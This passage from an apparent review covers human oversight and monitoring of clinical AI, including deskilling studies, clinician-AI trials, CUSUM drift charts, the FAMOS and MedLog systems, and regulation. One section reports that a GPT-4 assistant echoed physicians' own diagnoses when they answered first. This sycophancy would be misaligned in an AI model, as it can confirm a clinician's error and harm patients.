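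In a *Lancet* viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection (summary reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). Besides the pressures on clinicians, they point to harms that fall on particular combinations of groups, which a single reviewer cannot detect. The doctors who enrolled patients using the biased cost score had this problem, since no single record could reveal the bias. Abulibdeh and colleagues call continuous human oversight "structurally unrealistic" in poorer countries, where clinicians have very large caseloads.

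Abulibdeh and colleagues would involve more people in the process, whereas Price would eventually rely on fewer. They propose treating AI as one input to clinical deliberation, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and making the organisations that build and deploy the tools liable. Shifting liability seems the most practical of these, because hospitals and developers, unlike individual clinicians, can count errors across thousands of patients. However, it would not give clinicians more time unless the hospital decided that longer reviews would cost less than liability claims.

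### Whether using a model erodes the reviewer's skill

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

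Before the software was introduced, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when it was on, the rate was 25.3%. If only the "on" and "off" days had been compared, the software would have seemed to improve detection, although both rates were below the original one.

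Other changes could explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier endoscopists may find less. The patients were also slightly younger, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

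The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. Advanced adenomas, which matter most for preventing cancer, were found at about the same rate (0.062 per patient before and 0.063 after), though there were too few to rule out a moderate decline.

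In a published reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the effect "skill reallocation". They argued that when software reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, and recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that endoscopists would start to look for the software's markings instead of for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

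A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used polyp-finding software. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced ones improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their final rate did not differ significantly from their first.

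The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment, with a confidence interval of 11% to 47%. The estimate for experienced Norwegian endoscopists ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss, although they counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues, who measured skill after the software was removed, suggest that any loss may fade without it. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days. Their situation is the relevant one for reviewers, who have to catch errors while the model is in daily use.

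*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the team that ran a study with repeated use of such software, also reports that detection without the software did not decline. But it agrees that only large, long-term studies can determine the software's effect on patients.

### Where clinicians and models have done well together

The Swedish mammography trial by Gommers and colleagues is the strongest evidence for combining AI with human review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions. The comparison group had the usual two radiologists and no AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for about 106,000 women.

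| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. If they had recalled every woman whose images the software marked, specificity would probably have fallen, so they seem to have been good at dismissing the false marks.

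Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the number diagnosed between screenings had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The fall from 1.76 to 1.55 could be due to chance, though the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths. The trial supports this way of combining radiologists and software, but because no group used the software without a radiologist, it cannot show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

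Language models have produced more mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a clinician. This version analysed the case, listed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis.

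The 70 physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own answers first. Physicians without AI averaged 75%. The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Part of the gain in the group that answered first may come from a second look at the case. Its 75% baseline came from the same physicians' initial answers, and nobody revised their answers without AI. The other group had no second look, so its gain of about ten points is harder to dismiss. Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design for succeeding where the 2024 trial had failed. Their participants were also more used to such tools: 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial.

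Among physicians who answered before the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12, so they accepted much more good advice than bad. But the AI's answers were no longer independent of the physicians', even though the researchers had told the model to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. This is direct evidence of sycophancy, which can lead an AI to confirm a clinician's mistake.

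GPT-4 alone scored 87% in this trial, so there was no sign that adding a physician improved the score. Some writers conclude that human review should be dropped. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may eventually worsen results. In a survey the article cites, 99% of physicians said that doctors should keep the final say.

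Newer models would probably do even better on such cases. But written cases take away the reviewer's main advantage, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written down what matters, so the physician has no information that the model lacks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform physicians who use it. But it points out that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and calls for trials in live care.

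### What separates the settings where review works

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that human review works better when checking an output takes much less effort than doing the whole task. A mark on a mammogram or a box around a polyp shows the clinician where to look, which makes it quick to check. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, endoscopists found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with software of this kind and 40.4% without it. To check an LLM's diagnosis properly, a physician has to reason through the case again, and the model's fluent explanation may discourage that. The review article presents this as a hypothesis.

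The effort of checking cannot be the only reason reviewers follow a failing model. Participants in the heart-sound experiment did so even though each recording lasted only moments and they could replay it as often as they liked. Many murmurs are hard to judge, so listening again may not have helped. A quick check helps only if the reviewer can tell from it whether the model is right.

The English radiologists who missed unmarked cancers were good at dismissing false marks, so human review seems to catch a system's false alarms better than its omissions.

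Hospitals can also arrange the work so that a person's reading does not depend on the model's. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so a low risk score could not reassure them. Any examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement saves no reading time, whereas the one tested by Gommers and colleagues cut it by nearly half.

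Finally, these successes all come from studies in which researchers were watching the results. The software in the mammography trial evidently worked well throughout, so the trial could not test what radiologists would do if a scanner update made the software unreliable.

### Four conditions for meaningful review

A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen turns these concerns into requirements for hospitals. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the presence of a clinician is not enough. The clinician must also understand the system, have time to check its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able to act on that disagreement in practice. The hospital has to provide for these conditions from the purchase of a system to its retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

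A reviewer can have authority over an AI output without being able to intervene in the system that produces it. A ward doctor may be free to ignore a sepsis alert but have no way to stop it from appearing for the next patient, or even to report that it has become unreliable. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions record who reviews an output, when, with what information, and with what power to reverse a decision. A hospital that did this for a typical alert would probably find that the reviewer can override a single output and do little else.

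The conditions are sensible, but a reviewer can nominally meet them and still fail. The participants who classified heart sounds had as much time as they wanted and could reject any of the model's answers. They also knew what data the model had learned from and that its accuracy in validation was 96%, but nobody told them that this figure was already out of date by the first recording.

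## Monitoring a model in use

Counting mistakes would have exposed the failing heart-sound model early. It made five in the first 20 recordings, and a model that was 96% accurate would do that badly in only about one in 1,000 sets of 20. The participants could not count the mistakes because they did not learn which answers were right.

Hospitals monitor a model by routinely adding up its results over hundreds or thousands of patients. This lets them detect a change in a rate that no reviewer would notice from single cases. But monitoring is often difficult because the right answer may arrive late or never.

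### Signals that need outcomes and signals that do not

When a hospital knows patients' outcomes, it can compare a performance measure such as sensitivity with its value in validation, and act if it has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. Guan and colleagues call this supervised monitoring. Unsupervised monitoring doesn't require outcomes, because the hospital compares the model's inputs or scores with those from an earlier period.

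| Signal | When it is available | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | Within hours | The model may hardly use the input |
| Shift in scores or number of alerts | Within days | The patients may really be sicker or healthier |
| Share of outputs that staff override | Within days or weeks | Staff may follow wrong outputs or ignore right ones |
| Share of alerts that were correct | Days later for sepsis | The disease may have become rarer, or treatment may have worked |
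| Sensitivity | Days later for sepsis, at the next screening round for breast cancer | Nobody may have diagnosed the missed cases |
| Calibration | When the predicted period ends, such as 30 days after surgery | Treatment may have lowered the risk |
| Errors by patient group | Often months later, once there are enough cases | Small groups give unstable figures |

The early signals are less reliable guides to accuracy. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 publications, describes the relation between such indirect signals and a model's actual performance as "highly unpredictable". Missing inputs deserve the most attention because they had one of the strongest links with worsening calibration in Kopanitsa's study.

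Override rates are particularly hard to interpret. Noori and colleagues describe a small pilot (15 patients) at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City of a model that predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable pulse sensor. Clinicians judged its alerts correct more often in patients with the most severe tetanus, but they also ignored more of these alerts, perhaps because they already knew how ill the patients were. A hospital that saw only the rising share of ignored alerts could have concluded that the model was getting worse.

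Some signals that require outcome data are easier to interpret after an adjustment. When sepsis became half as common in the earlier example, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 38% to 22%, although the model's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Andersen and colleagues mention a measure called lift, which is that share divided by how common the condition is. In the example, lift rises from 5.4 to 6.4, so someone tracking it would not infer that the model had deteriorated.

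### The cumulative sum chart

If the sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the average number of cases it misses rises from 2.8 to 4.2 a week, assuming 14 sepsis cases a week. The weekly count varies by more than that by chance, so a hospital that looked at each week separately would probably see nothing unusual. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small excesses until the total is convincing evidence of a change.

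Each week, the hospital works out how far the count of missed cases is above or below its expected value, in standard deviations. This is the reading *z*. Here the expected value is 2.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so a week with four missed cases has a reading of 0.8. The hospital then updates a running total *S*:

*S* this week = max(0, *S* last week + *z* − *k*)

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit *h*. The table uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, with invented counts in which sensitivity falls at the start of week 4.

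| Week | Cases missed, of 14 | Reading minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 5 | +0.97 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.37 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 5 | +0.97 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 4 | +0.30 | 2.18 |
| 9 | 6 | +1.64 | 3.82 |
| 10 | 4 | +0.30 | 4.12 (alarm) |

The worst week had six missed cases, which would happen by chance about once in 23 weeks even if the model had not changed. Seven weeks of mostly high counts triggered the alarm.

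A lasting shift of one standard deviation produces an average reading of 1. Once the allowance is subtracted, the total grows by about 0.5 a week and reaches 4 in about eight weeks. The fall in the example is slightly smaller, at 0.93 standard deviations, so it takes about nine weeks to detect on average.

Andersen and colleagues ask how many patients a model has to misclassify before a hospital can detect the decline. In this example, it has to misclassify about 13 more than usual, compared with 70 more over a whole year. The hospital also has to wait for each outcome to be established, and the chart cannot shorten that wait.

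### False alarms, delay and too many charts

A lower limit detects a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. These are the approximate averages for a chart with an allowance of 0.5:

| Limit | Weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Weeks between false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 118 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 336 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 930 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 adds only two weeks of delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. These figures assume that the weekly readings follow a bell curve. Counts as small as 14 cases a week are more lopsided, so false alarms would be more frequent than the table shows.

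The trade-off becomes worse when a hospital runs many charts, as it must to find errors that affect one group of patients. Twenty independent charts, each with a limit of 4, would together give a false alarm about every 17 weeks. To return to one false alarm every 336 weeks across all the charts, the hospital would have to raise every limit to about 7. A shift of one standard deviation would then take about 14 weeks to detect.

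A loss of accuracy is hardest to detect in small groups. If a tenth of sepsis patients belong to one group, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% in that group shifts its weekly result by only about 0.6 standard deviations. By the same rough calculation, a chart for that group would take about 20 weeks to detect the fall with a limit of 4 and about 43 weeks with a limit of 7.

Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict than trying to avoid any false alarm. They also distinguish testing whether the data have changed from testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin that matters to patients. With enough data, even a change too small to matter can be statistically significant.

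Noori and colleagues tried such a chart on BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern, to track the gap in AUROC between men and women. Over the whole pilot, the model predicted circulatory failure with an AUROC of 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. In one 18-day period the gap reached 0.311, and the chart briefly passed its limit. The researchers attribute the alarm to small numbers, as only 64 women took part over 114 days, or about ten in each period.

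Errors affecting a group can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to chart that group separately. At Mount Sinai in New York, the model that predicts missed appointments gave evening patients an average risk of 31.7%, but 58.5% of them missed their appointments. Evening appointments accounted for 2,122 of 2.9 million predictions (0.07%), so the error did not show in the overall figures. The gap was still far too large to be due to chance. Splitting the results by time of day is enough to reveal it, but time of day is not one of the usual fairness categories.

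### FAMOS: monitoring without outcomes

Some systems combine several early signals. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested one of them in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. FAMOS analyses images inside each hospital's network and sends only summary figures to a shared dashboard. The researchers ran 1,462 past chest X-rays from two National Health Service trusts through two commercial AI tools to simulate live use. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

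FAMOS first looks for unusual images. At one trust it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and about 90% of those had a real quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The share flagged is not very informative, because the researchers had set the threshold so that just under a tenth of the images would exceed it.

FAMOS also tracks how often each tool reports each finding. On an ordinary chart, a run of older patients could look like a change in the tool, so FAMOS uses a risk-adjusted CUSUM. A logistic regression estimates the chance *p* that the tool will report the finding, given the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds ln(2 / (1 + *p*)) to a running total when the tool reports the finding and ln(1 / (1 + *p*)) when it does not. If *p* is 10%, these are +0.60 and −0.10. The total tends to fall while the tool behaves as before and to rise once the odds have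 doubled.

The charts gave four signals across the two tools. For example, one tool began to report an unfolded aorta, a common change in older people, less often than expected. But each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. With two charts per finding, one for increases and one for decreases, forty findings would produce four false alarms on average.

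The last signal is how often readers accept a tool's output. Four readers at each of two trusts judged 18 cases in each of ten sessions over three months. At one trust, experienced radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, and their agreement with the tools showed no trend. At the other, trainee radiologists did the reviews alongside their clinical and on-call duties, and their agreement rose, on a fitted trend, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last.

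Luis and colleagues suggest this could be growing automation bias, but acknowledge it could also be justified trust, since nobody established which outputs were right. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits, and one of the four trainees agreed with the tools less over time. A hospital could distinguish bias from justified trust by including some cases with known errors and counting how many of those errors readers accept.

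The study shows that a hospital can collect these signals quickly, with an average delay of 20 seconds between receiving an image and displaying the results. The researchers did not introduce any known fault for FAMOS to find, so the study does not show whether the signals can detect a failing tool. The platform also deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, so the researchers could analyse images and findings at only one of the two trusts.

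### MedLog: keeping a record of every use

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for recording each run of a medical AI model. Its nine fields cover the record's own details, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, any intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and users' feedback. The software creates the record when the model starts, so failed runs are recorded too. Staff or other software can add the outcome weeks later.

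Hospitals can use a record of this kind to measure a problem that staff report. Intensive care staff in Bern said that BEACON sounded too many alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came within an hour of admission, at about the same rate for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable. The unit stopped sending doctors alarms during that first hour, when they are usually with the patient anyway.

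Hospitals can also use MedLog to monitor an LLM without outcome data, by checking whether its answers conflict. The hospital at the University of California San Diego used an LLM to answer questions about sepsis care from patients' notes, and asked each question several times. Pairs of answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time. But when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already been discharged, the LLM gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of patients. This method identifies answers that need checking, but it misses errors that the LLM makes every time.

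The format is still a proposal, and hospitals would have to decide how much to keep. The New York model alone generated 2.9 million records in eight months. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full records during a pilot or after a major update, and samples at other times. They also suggest keeping summaries for longer than detailed records, which would help avoid the kind of loss that FAMOS had.

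### When the outcomes themselves mislead

Even complete records can misrepresent a model's accuracy. Successful treatment can make a stable model appear to deteriorate, and a harmful treatment policy can raise the model's AUROC.

Staff who have seen the output can also influence the label, as when a sepsis alert prompts the tests that make it look correct. Lactate tests provide part of the evidence for circulatory failure. In Bern, doctors ordered one within four hours of 74% of BEACON's circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms did not necessarily cause this difference, because the patients who set them off may also have looked ill to the doctors.

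Monitoring inputs, by contrast, can raise alarms about changes that do little or no harm, such as Clalit's new test kit. A monitoring team that investigates many such alarms and finds nothing may start to ignore them, as clinicians do.

Logging who received an alert, when, and what staff did next helps analysts account for the effect of treatment on outcomes. They can look separately at patients whose alerts never reached anyone, perhaps because of a technical fault. The log still cannot show what would have happened to a treated patient without the alert.

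A hospital can address the problem of labels through blind review, in which clinicians who have not seen the model's output decide which patients in a random sample had the condition. This takes a lot of time when the model rarely misses a case. In the sepsis example, reviewers who examined 600 patients without an alarm would find about ten missed cases, or about 15 if sensitivity had fallen to 70%. The review would take 100 hours at ten minutes a patient, and the difference between ten and 15 cases could still be due to chance. Sampling more heavily from patients with scores just below the threshold would find more missed cases in the same time.

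LLMs might make such reviews cheaper. The FDA has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to test a panel of LLMs that would judge AI-written reports on a million radiology examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). People would still need to check some of the panel's judgments, since different LLMs can make the same mistakes.

Withholding the model's output for some patients solves both problems, because the model then affects neither their treatment nor their labels. Chislett and colleagues examined this option, known as a hold-out group. The model can still score these patients in the background for later comparison, as in a silent trial.

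The objection to withholding alerts is that the patients affected lose any benefit the model brings. Suppose alerts lower deaths among patients with sepsis from 10% to 8%. If the hospital withheld alerts from 5% of its 10,000 yearly admissions, the group would include about 35 patients with sepsis, and about 0.7 more of them would die each year. The hospital would know the model's sensitivity only to within 13 percentage points. To get within 5 points, it would have to withhold alerts from about a third of all patients, and about five more would die each year.

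Withholding a model's output from some patients would be hard to defend if the model had a proven benefit. If no trial has shown a benefit, nobody knows which group is better off, and withholding the output resembles an ordinary randomised trial, which would need ethical review. Hospitals that introduce a model gradually could also use the wards still waiting for it as a comparison, since patients there would not be receiving alerts yet. But that comparison would end once every ward had the model, and most drift happens after that.

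### What to do after an alarm

The response to drift should depend on its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest judging drift by its cause, speed, size and effect on patients. If a laboratory connection has failed, the hospital should repair it before changing the model, because a model adjusted to faulty data will be wrong again once the connection works.

Recalibration is the smallest change to the model itself. The hospital fits a new intercept and slope to recent outcomes and uses them to correct each predicted risk. This is quick, but it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it could not have restored System D's falling AUROC in Kopanitsa's study. When drift affects only one type of equipment, a separate threshold may be enough. For the mammography model whose recalls tripled, Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a threshold for each version of the machine's software.

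Retraining can adapt a model to new patterns, but it needs many recent cases with reliable labels. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new data loses patterns it had learned for rare diseases or small groups of patients. Developers can reduce this by including old cases in the new training data or by leaving parts of the model fixed.

Returning to an earlier version is fast and works well if an update caused the problem, but it does not help if the patients or the equipment have changed. If a supplier runs the LLM, the hospital can return to an earlier version only if the supplier keeps it available.

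Suspending a model stops its correct alerts as well as its errors. Even with a sensitivity of 70%, the model in the example flags 490 of 700 sepsis cases a year, and staff used to relying on it may miss some of those without it. In a talk reported in *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the American patient safety organisation ECRI, urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. The article distinguishes between overriding a single output, suspending the tool across a unit and declaring it safe to use again, and recommends drills to test the plan.

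### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best figures come from an American survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. The table shows what those hospitals said about evaluating it.

| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
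|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023, and the share that did so for bias rose from 44%. The survey had separate questions on the three types of evaluation, so it does not show how many hospitals check for bias after a model is introduced. A hospital that reported checking for bias could have done so only once, before anyone used the model.

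The figures may also be too favourable. Only about half of the hospitals responded, usually through their chief information officer. A hospital that audited a model once could give the same answer as one that checks it every week. Hardly any hospitals reported doing no monitoring, but nearly a fifth did not know. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate their models.

Different ways of counting explain some of the conflicting figures in other publications. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* says that in 2024 only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after introducing them, which appears to be the share that monitored all or most models. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that fewer than half of the hospitals using predictive tools had checked them for bias. That is close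 to the 44% that checked all or most of their models in 2023, but 73% had checked at least some.

### What regulators require of makers

US device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. This rule works better for a broken pump than for a model whose sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, because each additional missed case looks like an ordinary one. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

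The FDA has published more specific expectations, but much of this work is unfinished. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency now aims to finish it in fiscal year 2027. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure performance in real use and detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which Edwards (2026) describes in *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*.

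In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let makers specify updates in advance (ArentFox Schiff, *Beyond the Algorithm*). A maker with such a plan can respond to drift without submitting a new application for each planned change, but the plans are optional.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring makers to collect and analyse data on how each device performs for as long as it is in use, and to report serious incidents. Great Britain strengthened its own rules on monitoring devices after sale in June 2025. Rotalinti and colleagues, whose working group the UK regulator hosted, explain that a maker must show that its device performs as intended throughout its life.

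These rules do not specify which measures to track, how often to track them, or how large a decline should prompt action. Andersen and colleagues found only one guideline on monitoring clinical AI, and it contained little about specific measures or statistical methods.

The duties also fall on makers, but hospitals hold most of the outcome data that a maker would need to calculate sensitivity or calibration. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to Health Data Management, ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help develop the method, and Schabacker gave no timetable. ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has begun to receive them.
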